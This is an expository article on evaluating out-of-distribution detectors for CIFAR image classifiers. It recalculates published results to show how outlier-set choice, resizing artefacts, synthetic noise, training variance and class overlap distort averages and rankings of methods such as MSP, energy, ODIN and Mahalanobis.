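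In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, LSUN-Crop accounts for most of the improvement from MSP to energy. The average FPR95 across six outlier datasets fell from 80.4% with MSP to 73.6% with energy. On LSUN-Crop it fell by 31 points, from 66.5% to 35.3%. It changed by less than four points on each of the other five sets, and rose slightly on SVHN. Without LSUN-Crop, the averages would be 83.2% for MSP and 81.3% for energy.

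In the same CIFAR-100 results, the Mahalanobis score's clear lead among methods that leave the network unchanged depends on two datasets, LSUN-Resize and iSUN. Its FPR95 averaged 54.0% over all six sets, but ranged from 21% on LSUN-Resize and 26% on iSUN to 89% on Places365 and 91% on LSUN-Crop. Without LSUN-Resize and iSUN, its average rises to 69.2%, barely better than the 70.3% for energy. Its average AUROC falls to 78.5%, below energy's 79.8%, although it led by 4.6 points over all six sets.

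### ODIN's lead on CIFAR-100

Wang, Vaze and Han report a similar case in the supplement to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 five times and averaged the AUROC over the runs. The right column and the last row are recalculated.

| Outliers | MSP | Energy | ODIN | ODIN minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.56 | 85.71 | 97.47 | +13.91 |
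| Textures | 78.38 | 79.50 | 77.05 | −1.33 |
| LSUN | 78.21 | 77.12 | 90.49 | +12.28 |
| LSUN-Resize | 79.60 | 82.19 | 77.59 | −2.01 |
| iSUN | 79.07 | 81.72 | 79.38 | +0.31 |
| Places365 | 73.56 | 73.26 | 71.96 | −1.60 |
| Published average | 78.73 | 79.92 | 82.32 | +3.59 |
| Without SVHN and LSUN | 77.65 | 79.17 | 76.50 | −1.16 |

ODIN has the best average of the three scores, but its lead comes entirely from two datasets, as Wang and colleagues note. On the other four, it does slightly worse than MSP on average, and energy does best. A user who expected outliers like house numbers would have good reason to choose ODIN, but someone who saw only the averages would wrongly expect it to help with textures too.

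The datasets that help a method in one paper may not help it in another. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.3% for ODIN on SVHN with their CIFAR-100 network, below MSP's 71.4% and 30 points below the figure in the table. "LSUN" in the table is probably LSUN-Crop, since other tables in the supplement use that name. If so, the dataset that accounted for most of energy's FPR95 gain in one paper slightly favours MSP in the other, at least in AUROC. The two papers used different networks, and ODIN's settings may also have differed.

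### Synthetic noise in the average

Some averages include computer-generated images. Three of the eight outlier sets that Hendrycks and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 were synthetic: Gaussian noise, noise made only of extreme pixel values, and blobs. Averaging over only the five sets of natural images raises MSP's mean FPR95 from 34.9% to 40.3% and Outlier Exposure's from 9.5% to 14.9%.

On CIFAR-10, the difference between MSP and Outlier Exposure is almost the same with or without the synthetic images, at 25.4 points. Including them makes the problem look closer to solved, though, because Outlier Exposure then leaves 27% of MSP's false alarms rather than 37%.

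On CIFAR-100, the choice of outlier datasets also affects the measured improvement. Outlier Exposure lowered the published average false alarm rate from 62.7% to 38.5%, or 24 points. On natural images alone, the average fell from 70.0% to 53.3%, or 17 points. The smallest improvement was on CIFAR-10 images, where the rate fell from 64.9% to 62.1%.

Including noise sets in the average can also make a new method look worse. With a VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor found that their confidence output lowered the average FPR95 on the five natural sets from 41.6% with MSP to 19.1%. But it raised FPR95 from 21% to 66% on uniform noise and from 31% to 84% on Gaussian noise. An average over all seven sets would be 37.1% for MSP and 35.0% for their method, which makes the large improvement on natural sets look negligible. They left the noise sets out of their pooled test. With their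 DenseNet, including noise would instead have increased the method's advantage from 12 points to 19.

Averages with and without noise datasets are both valid, but they measure different things. If noise is included to represent, for example, a broken camera sensor, its result is more useful reported separately than as a quarter or more of an average that otherwise covers photographs.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD averages

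OpenOOD (Zhang et al.) reports two AUROC averages instead of one, the first over the two near-OOD sets and the second over the four far-OOD sets. This shows when a method improves on only one group. It also avoids implicitly giving the far group twice the weight of the near group, as a single average over all six sets would.

The CIFAR outlier sets were divided by content into near and far groups. The far sets were expected to be easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR in both subject and low-level statistics. This was true for MSP on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 88.0% for the near group and 90.7% for the far group. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 80.3% for near and 77.8% for far. Energy showed the same reversal on CIFAR-100, with 80.9% for near and 79.8% for far.

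The MSP result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations over three training runs were only 0.1 and 0.4 points. The simplest explanation is that MSP measures how the classifier divides its probability among its classes, not similarity in content. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal may resemble several of the 100 classes, so the classifier splits the probability between them, while a strange texture may happen to match one class strongly.

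The CIFAR groups are based on content, so a "near" dataset is not always a hard one. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this approach, so under the same protocol Zhang and colleagues grouped its outlier datasets by how difficult each had proved for detectors.

*Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Rambour and Thome, 2024) uses three groups. The near group again contains Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, the middle group contains the scene datasets LSUN and Places365, and the far group contains Textures and SVHN. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP's AUROC was 77.1% on the near group, 75.6% on the middle group and 83.7% on the far group. The middle group was the hardest and the far group the easiest, so the reversal in OpenOOD does not hold for every network and selection of datasets.

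Their CIFAR-10 results show that a single average can hide differences between outlier datasets. Their own method models the features of each class as a Gaussian, then corrects the resulting density with a small neural network. The table gives FPR95 in percent. SSD is the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1.

| Method | Near | Middle | Far | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
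| MSP | 57.0 | 51.6 | 36.0 | 48.2 |
| Energy | 45.2 | 34.7 | 17.8 | 32.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.3 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 32.9 |
| SSD | 51.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 35.1 |
| Lafon and colleagues' method | 47.5 | 41.0 | 8.7 | 32.4 |

Energy, nearest neighbours and the new method have almost the same published average, but the new method accepts about half as many far outliers as the other two and more of the near and middle ones. Anyone choosing between them would need the results for each group.

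The table also probably contains a misprint. It gives nearest neighbours an average of 32.9%, but the three group results average 32.0%. If the group results are correct, nearest neighbours has the lowest average in the table, ahead of the method that Lafon and colleagues propose.

Even within a group, which method does better can depend on the metric. On the near group, energy had a much lower FPR95 than MSP (45.2% against 57.0%) but a slightly lower AUROC (87.6% against 88.0%).

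### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in how well they detect outliers, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Zhang and colleagues report the standard deviation over three runs. On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 90.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and energy had 91.2% with 0.9. The half-point difference is smaller than energy's standard deviation. Energy's 2.0-point lead on CIFAR-100 far-OOD is more convincing, because the standard deviations there were only 0.4 and 0.6.

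These standard deviations don't show whether energy is consistently better than MSP, because both scores were computed on the same three networks, and a network that is unusually good at detection may raise both. Suppose MSP had AUROCs of 90.2%, 90.7% and 91.2% on the three networks, and energy had 90.7%, 91.3% and 91.6%. Each score has a standard deviation of about half a point, as large as the average difference between them. But energy is higher on every network, by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The separate standard deviations could be the same even if the order of the two scores changed from run to run.

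Detection performance also varies more than classification accuracy. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs, with three networks for each length. The AUROC on SVHN had a much larger standard deviation than the accuracy. Longer training always improved the accuracy, but the AUROC seemed to fall after 200 epochs.

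The training schedule can matter more than the choice of score. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a loss designed for open-set recognition, using two schedules. The energy score's average AUROC over six outlier sets was 90.2% after 100 epochs and 95.2% after 600 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule. On SVHN, the AUROC rose from 79.1% to 96.5%, even though the networks' accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Researchers who compare their own newly trained network with averages copied from earlier papers could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

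### Rankings that depend on the outliers

Tajwar and colleagues examined how stable the ranking of methods is. They paired three training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with seven outlier sets and removed pairs whose two datasets were identical or shared many classes, which left 16 pairs. They used the same type of network throughout and chose all settings without looking at outliers, so ODIN used a temperature of 1000 and did not alter the pixels.

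Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12. ODIN beat MSP on 14. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than the others, which is true if "consistently" means on every pair, but 14 out of 16 is still a strong tendency. Mahalanobis lost to MSP only when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the outliers were CIFAR-10 or STL-10, both datasets of object photographs.

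The amount of training data had a larger effect. With 10% of the training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12, and MSP on 7 instead of 14. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. Here even the overall order changes, so choosing better outlier sets would not produce a ranking that holds for both amounts of data.

They also built two small two-dimensional examples to show that such reversals do not come only from implementation details. In one, the outliers lie far beyond one of the two classes, on the side away from the decision boundary. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP ranks every outlier above every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 100%.

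In the other example, the outliers lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points. MSP gets an AUROC of 100%, and nearest distance gets 32.5%. This example is weaker evidence against distance methods as a group. When Tajwar and colleagues used the average distance to each class instead of the distance to the nearest point, the AUROC rose to 100%, because a few stray points have little effect on an average.

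Counting wins ignores how large they are. On the five outlier sets for CIFAR-10, ODIN beat MSP on three, by less than one point each time. It lost by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6.7 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. ODIN has more wins, but its average AUROC is lower, at 86.7% against 87.8% for MSP.

Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the general problem is too broad and researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods behave consistently. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and also found no single winner, which they attribute partly to inconsistent evaluation. A common protocol can remove differences in networks and preparation, but some inconsistency would remain because a method that works well on digits would not necessarily work as well on unfamiliar animals.

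### What a sound report contains

A table with a separate result for every outlier set is the most useful, because readers can calculate any average they want from it. All the recalculations above were possible only because the papers printed such tables, often in an appendix. If a paper also gives averages, separate averages for near and far sets are more informative than one overall figure, and synthetic noise should have its own group. The caption should list the sets in each group and identify the positive class.

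A paper should report results from several independently trained networks, with the standard deviation across them. When two post-hoc scores use the same networks, the paper should also report the difference between their results on each network, and the mean and spread of those differences.

Ranks are a useful check on the average because one extreme result cannot dominate them. The table below ranks the four scores that Liu and colleagues applied to their unmodified CIFAR-10 network by FPR95 on each set, with 1 as the best. The ranks are recalculated from their results.

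| Outliers | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 (4) | 52.79 (3) | 49.12 (2) | 15.00 (1) |
| SVHN | 48.49 (4) | 35.59 (3) | 33.55 (2) | 12.89 (1) |
| Places365 | 59.48 (3) | 40.14 (1) | 57.40 (2) | 68.57 (4) |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 (3) | 8.26 (1) | 15.52 (2) | 39.22 (4) |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 (4) | 27.58 (2) | 26.62 (1) | 42.62 (3) |
| iSUN | 56.03 (4) | 33.68 (2) | 32.05 (1) | 44.18 (3) |
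| Average FPR95 | 51.04 | 33.01 | 35.71 | 37.08 |
| Average rank | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Energy has the best average FPR95, but ODIN has the best average rank and beats energy on four of the six datasets. ODIN wins each of those four by less than four points, while energy wins by 17 points on Places365 and by 7 on LSUN-Crop. Mahalanobis is best by a wide margin on Textures and SVHN and worst on Places365 and LSUN-Crop.

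Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared. Without Mahalanobis, ODIN's average rank would be 1.33 and energy's 1.67. Ranks ignore the size of the differences between methods, so a paper that reports ranks should also give the differences on each dataset. Energy's FPR95 is higher than ODIN's by 3.7 points on Textures, 2.0 on SVHN, 1.6 on iSUN and 1.0 on LSUN-Resize, but lower by 17.3 points on Places365 and 7.3 on LSUN-Crop. Without Places365, ODIN would have a slightly better average FPR95 than energy, 31.4% against 31.6%.

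## Resizing artefacts, simple image statistics and class overlap

The images in LSUN-Resize, iSUN and the resized version of Tiny ImageNet contain artefacts from the software used to resize them. A detector can respond to these artefacts without using the content of the images, so a good result on these sets may be weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar objects. Some outlier sets also include photographs of cats, dogs and other classes the classifier was trained on, and the benchmark counts it as an error when a detector accepts one of these photographs as in-distribution.

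### What careless shrinking does to an image

Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels a side replaces each 8×8 block with a single pixel. A careful method averages the block. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one of the 64 pixels and discards the rest. This makes little difference in a patch of clear sky, where all 64 are alike. In grass or brickwork, the copied pixel may be a highlight while the one from the next block is a shadow. The small image then has abrupt, grainy jumps in brightness where averaging would have produced a smooth middle tone.

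If the pixels in a block varied independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average would have a standard deviation of $\sigma/8$, while a single copied pixel would keep the full $\sigma$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so averaging still reduces the variation, but by less than this.

Copying can also create patterns that the photograph never had, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a fence repeats every seven pixels and the program keeps every eighth pixel. Each kept pixel is one pixel further along the fence's pattern than the last, so the small image shows broad stripes that repeat every 56 pixels of the original.

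Programs can produce different images with the same resizing method. Bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest pixels, which works for enlarging an image. When an image is shrunk by a factor of eight, each new pixel replaces 64 original ones, and the method ignores 60 of them unless the program widens the area it blends. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) cites a study of this problem in OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow that found bicubic resizing in the Pillow library the most reliable.

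### Detecting the artefacts without a classifier

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files looked noisy and tested whether a very simple rule could find them. They measured the roughness of an image $x$ by its total variation,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} \big(x_i - x_j\big)^2,$$

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 100, 110, 120 and 130 contributes 300, while 100, 130, 100 and 130 contributes 2,700. Their "smoothness score" is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the training images, so it flags images that are unusually rough or unusually smooth. It needs no neural network and no class labels.

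The table compares this score's AUROC, in percent, with that of MSP from a ResNet-18 that Tack and colleagues trained normally on CIFAR-10. "FIX" marks the corrected sets they made, and the blends are mixtures of CIFAR-10 images.

| Outliers | Smoothness score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Resize | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 66.2 | 75.4 |
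| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1 | 87.5 |

On both resized sets, a graininess measure that uses a single subtraction did better than maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses a trained classifier. On the corrected sets, the graininess measure was close to guessing while MSP stayed above 87%, so only a small part of MSP's result on the resized sets comes from the artefacts. But a result of 90% on LSUN-Resize could come from either a detector like MSP or one that measures graininess.

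The score probably flags SVHN because its images are too smooth, rather than too rough like those of LSUN-Resize, since house numbers compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images and LSUN-Resize images to larger ones. The value of 44.1% for LSUN (FIX) means that its images tend to be slightly closer to the average CIFAR roughness than the CIFAR test images are.

For LSUN (FIX), Tack and colleagues drew 1,000 images from each of the ten LSUN training classes and shrank them with a PyTorch function. For ImageNet (FIX), they drew 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet after dropping four classes, such as "airliner" and "ambulance", that overlap with CIFAR-10. The corrected sets therefore use different photographs from the old ones, as well as better resizing. The change of photographs matters little for LSUN, because both versions show the same scene types, but the two ImageNet sets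 show different objects.

They then tested several detectors on the old and new sets. Some learn without class labels, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated. CSI, their own method, is contrastive. It trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images, and it treats a rotated copy as a different image. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10.

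| Method | LSUN-Resize | LSUN (FIX) | Tiny ImageNet, resized | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction, no labels | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| MSP, ordinary training | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| MSP, contrastive training with labels | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 |
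| MSP, CSI training with labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

Every result fell. Rotation prediction lost 11.5 points on LSUN, while ordinary MSP lost only 3.2. The artefacts had also exaggerated the differences between methods. When labels were used, CSI led ordinary contrastive training by 3.5 points on LSUN-Resize but by only 0.5 on LSUN (FIX), where the contrastive result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

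### The same photographs shrunk four ways

To isolate the effect of resizing, Anirudh and Thiagarajan shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test images with Pillow using four interpolation methods. The table gives the percentage of the resized images that a ResNet-34 accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR images. The Gram matrices method records how strongly pairs of features respond together at each layer and flags unusual values. AMP, Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, chooses a separate temperature for each image.

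| Training set | Method | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
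| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

The three smoother interpolation methods gave results within about four points of one another, while nearest-neighbour results differed more. On CIFAR-10, Gram matrices were nearly perfect with nearest-neighbour resizing but no better than MSP with smoother resizing. This is probably because the method uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and fine texture, and nearest-neighbour copying alters both.

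Resizing also changed the comparison between MSP and energy. With a CIFAR-100 network, energy accepted 17 points fewer outliers than MSP on the nearest-neighbour images but 5 points more on the bilinear ones. Testing only on the jagged nearest-neighbour images would therefore show a large advantage for energy that disappears when the same photographs are resized with bilinear interpolation.

Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider their nearest-neighbour version the closest to LSUN-Resize. OpenOOD avoids the problem by leaving LSUN out of its CIFAR outliers, but *Catalyst* still reported results on LSUN-Resize and iSUN in 2026, six years after the corrected sets appeared. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) also list LSUN among the usual outlier sets for small images. They criticise CIFAR-based tests for low resolution, limited variety and outlier sets that contain familiar classes.

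### What pixel values alone can reveal

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, used a baseline that is almost as simple as the smoothness score. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time. Such a mixture gives a pixel value $v$ the density

$$p(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_j\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2),$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Images with a low likelihood under the mixture count as outliers.

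The next table gives their average precision, a common estimate of AUPR. The right column gives the average precision of random guessing, assuming outliers are the positive class and the test uses all the images. For the last row, they left one CIFAR-10 class out of training, used it as the outlier class, and averaged the results over all ten choices.

| Outliers | Average precision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
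| LSUN-Resize | 99.77 | 50 |
| iSUN | 99.21 | 47 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03 | 50 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84 | 50 |
| LSUN-Crop | 58.06 | 50 |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class | 11.17 | 10 |

The results on the held-out classes show that the mixture does not capture image content. It still reached 97% or more on four of the five usual outlier sets, in the same range as the specialised methods of the time.

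Jagged edges may be only part of the explanation. If the mixture scores each value separately, shuffling an image's pixels would not change its likelihood, so the values themselves must be distributed differently from those in CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour copying could contribute to this difference, because it keeps very bright and very dark pixels that averaging would blend away. But the mixture also detected the cropped Tiny ImageNet patches, which were made without shrinking anything to 32 pixels.

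LSUN-Crop is the exception. According to Ahmed and Courville, most of its patches are nearly uniform in colour and texture, and the mixture assigns such patches a high likelihood. They got an average precision of about 87.5% on this set with another trivial rule, which measures how much edge an image contains. Each of the five sets can therefore be detected with a simple statistic, but none of these rules works for all five.

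Greyscale outliers are even easier to detect. Copying one channel into red, green and blue makes the three values equal at every pixel, so a program could flag every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image by checking for equality. It would wrongly flag only the few CIFAR photographs that are themselves grey. Normalisation shifts and scales the channels by slightly different amounts, but these amounts are the same for every image, so the program could check for a fixed relation between the channels instead.

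A classifier's detection score does not automatically use such a cue, because nothing in ordinary training teaches a network that lack of colour means "none of these classes". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 network, with natural images as the training outliers. This improved detection on most outlier sets but not on MNIST. They suggest that MNIST is too different from natural images for the training to carry over. Poor detection on MNIST therefore does not mean that the digits are hard to tell from photographs.

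### Why simple images can get a high likelihood

Generative models that estimate the probability density of whole images give SVHN images a high density, as in the PixelCNN++ example given earlier, although unfamiliar images should have a low density. Nalisnick and colleagues described this problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, first posted in 2018. Tack and colleagues quote an AUROC of only 8.3% for both PixelCNN++ and Glow, another generative model.

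The explanation from Nalisnick and colleagues, which Ahmed and Courville also apply to LSUN-Crop, is that one dataset can "sit inside" another. SVHN pixels have a similar average to CIFAR-10 pixels but vary less. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as a 32×32 colour image does, and each is independently normal with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the training images and 0.5 for the outliers. Under the correct model of the training images, the log density is

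$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2.$$

The sum averages 3,072 for training images and 768 for outliers, so the outliers' log density is higher by 1,152 on average. The sum's standard deviation across training images is only about 78. Practically every outlier therefore has a higher density than every training image, and AUROC is close to 0% even though the model is exactly right.

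The image with the highest density is a uniform grey square, in which every value is 0, but no training image looks like that. The training images lie where the density is lower, because far more possible images deviate from grey by a typical amount than by almost nothing.

Image complexity gives another view of the same effect. In principle, a density model can compress an image to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Simple images need fewer bits, so they have a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 learns, among other things, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and this tendency is stronger in SVHN's images of house numbers than in CIFAR-10 images. SVHN images also have smaller PNG files, which is consistent with this explanation.

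In 2019, Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction that compares the number of bits the model uses to encode an image with the size of the file that an ordinary compression program produces. Simple images take few bits either way, so the comparison largely cancels the effect of simplicity and measures how much better the model does than a program with no knowledge of CIFAR. According to the results that Tack and colleagues quote, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 92.9% for PixelCNN++ and to 95.0% for Glow.

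On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, the correction raised PixelCNN++'s score only from 52.6% to 53.5%, while Glow's rose from 58.2% to 73.6%. So for PixelCNN++, the correction removes a misleading clue but does little to help the model recognise content.

Li and colleagues argue that density is the wrong quantity even for a perfect model, and illustrate this with numbers instead of images. In their example, the in-distribution numbers are normal with mean 0 and the outliers are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the true in-distribution density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model whose peak is far to the left of 0 reaches 92.1%, because it gives lower numbers higher scores and the outliers tend to be larger. Detection depends on how likely $x$ is under the training distribution relative to how likely it is among outliers, and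 the training density gives only the first of these.

### Outlier sets that contain familiar classes

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined what the outlier images show in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the paper behind the SCOOD benchmark. Tiny ImageNet, for example, contains three classes of cat and six breeds of dog, and the usual benchmark counts all of them as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network trained to recognise cats and dogs. To get a perfect score, a detector would have to tell CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs.

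They first relabelled every image from a matching class as in-distribution. They then searched the remaining classes by hand for images that happen to include an object from an in-distribution class, such as a dog sitting in a bucket, and relabelled those too. The next table gives the number of images they relabelled.

| Outlier set | Images | Moved for CIFAR-10 | Moved for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
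| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |
| Textures, SVHN, the other CIFAR set | 41,672 | 0 | 0 |

LSUN has no overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes, but 24% of its images belong to CIFAR-100 classes, such as beds and bridges. A detector that responded only to the class of object would accept about 95% of these images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100, so it would accept at least roughly 23% of LSUN. In the energy paper, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 21% of LSUN-Resize. It must have rejected some objects from CIFAR-100 classes because of how their pictures look, as expected if it picks up the resizing artefacts.

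The same reasoning applies to Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the limit is about 11%. Yang and colleagues tested published detectors and found that some fell far below this limit. They then changed the test one step at a time. They first replaced the test images with the labelled validation images, then switched from nearest-neighbour to bilinear interpolation, and finally changed the labels. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers, and UDG, which Yang and colleagues developed, learns from a mixture of unlabelled images.

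| Method | Test images, nearest | Validation images, nearest | Validation images, bilinear | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

For ODIN, energy and UDG, changing the interpolation worsened the results most and relabelling worsened them least, so the artefacts distorted these results more than the class overlap did. The first step is puzzling because energy's error rose from under 2% to 23% even though the test and validation images show the same 200 classes. Some other difference between the files may be responsible.

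Relabelling moves images that resemble CIFAR from the outlier group to the in-distribution group. This makes detection easier by removing difficult outliers, but harder by adding unusual in-distribution images. The 1,207 added images make up 11% of the new in-distribution group, and the threshold is set to reject only 5% of that group, so unusual cats and dogs can shift the threshold considerably. AUROC depends less on the tail of the in-distribution scores, and for the energy score it rose slightly, from 90.2% to 90.4%.

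The moved images are unusual for a CIFAR network. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 92.5% of the combined set after the Tiny ImageNet images were added, so it must have got about 72% of the added images right. For CIFAR-100 the same calculation gives 41%, compared with 77% on the original test set. These accuracies suggest that the two sources differ noticeably in appearance, although Yang and colleagues describe the difference as negligible. Some of the errors may instead come from pictures with several objects in them.

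On the SCOOD sets for CIFAR-10, energy accepted fewer outliers than MSP on average (50.0% against 58.3%) but had a lower AUROC (83.8% against 89.3%). On CIFAR-100, MSP, ODIN and energy all accepted between 81% and 82% of outliers. Researchers still work with this setting; for instance, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to sort its unlabelled training images.

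OpenOOD uses the same relabelling but discards the overlapping images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365 and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet, four fewer than the SCOOD count. With these images removed, the scores don't depend on whether a detector should accept an unusual example of a CIFAR class, such as an odd-looking dog. They say the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 are the same as for CIFAR-10. If the same images were removed for both, at least 1,422 Places365 photographs containing CIFAR-100 objects are still in the test as outliers, about 4% of the set.

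### A new class or any change in appearance

These choices reflect a disagreement about what an outlier is. In the older view, an image is an outlier if it comes from a different distribution in any respect, including its sharpness or the camera that took it. Yang and colleagues count an image as an outlier only if its class is not among the training classes. They argue that a model that rejects every car photographed in a new way would be useless in a self-driving vehicle.

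Ahmed and Courville reach the same conclusion by considering what the classifier is for. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed, and lower confidence because of the surroundings would be a bias. They recommend holding out one class of a dataset at a time, as in the last row of their table, so that the familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same source and are prepared in the same way.

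OpenOOD takes the same position, defining outliers by class. In its full-spectrum detection setting, Zhang and colleagues add blurred and otherwise altered photographs of familiar classes to the images a detector should accept. So far they do this only for ImageNet. The setting is very difficult for current methods.

In one experiment, Anirudh and Thiagarajan use strongly blurred ImageNet photographs as outliers. AMP separates them from the sharp originals with an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 93.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In a full-spectrum test, which counts blurred images of known classes as in-distribution, this sensitivity to blur would lower a detector's result. Both choices can be defended, depending on what the detector is for. Someone who wants a warning before the classifier makes a mistake has reason to flag images on which its accuracy falls from 95% to 72%, whatever they show,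 but an alarm for every blurred picture of a known species would not help someone trying to discover new ones.

Li and colleagues agree that users must choose between coping with changes in appearance and detecting them. Their more radical main claim is that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones, however carefully researchers build the benchmark. Logit-based scores measure the network's uncertainty about which class to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether an image produces unusual features. Neither type of score measures whether the image belongs to a new class.

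In one of their examples, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of its test images correctly. The features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above guessing. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, because cats were the only furry animals in its training data.

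The opposite failure occurs when familiar images are ambiguous. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier's predictions for them should be uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 60%. They also point out that more training data reduces uncertainty about a classifier's weights, which can make methods that rely on this uncertainty worse at detecting outliers.

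These experiments show convincingly that detection can fail for reasons no scoring formula will fix, but not that it usually fails. A network with three classes can discard nearly everything about an animal, but one trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to distinguish cats from dogs and deer from horses. The features it learns for this also help somewhat with detecting outliers. In the experiments of Tack and colleagues, MSP has an AUROC of 85.8% against CIFAR-100, well below the 100% of perfect detection but well above the 50% expected from guessing.

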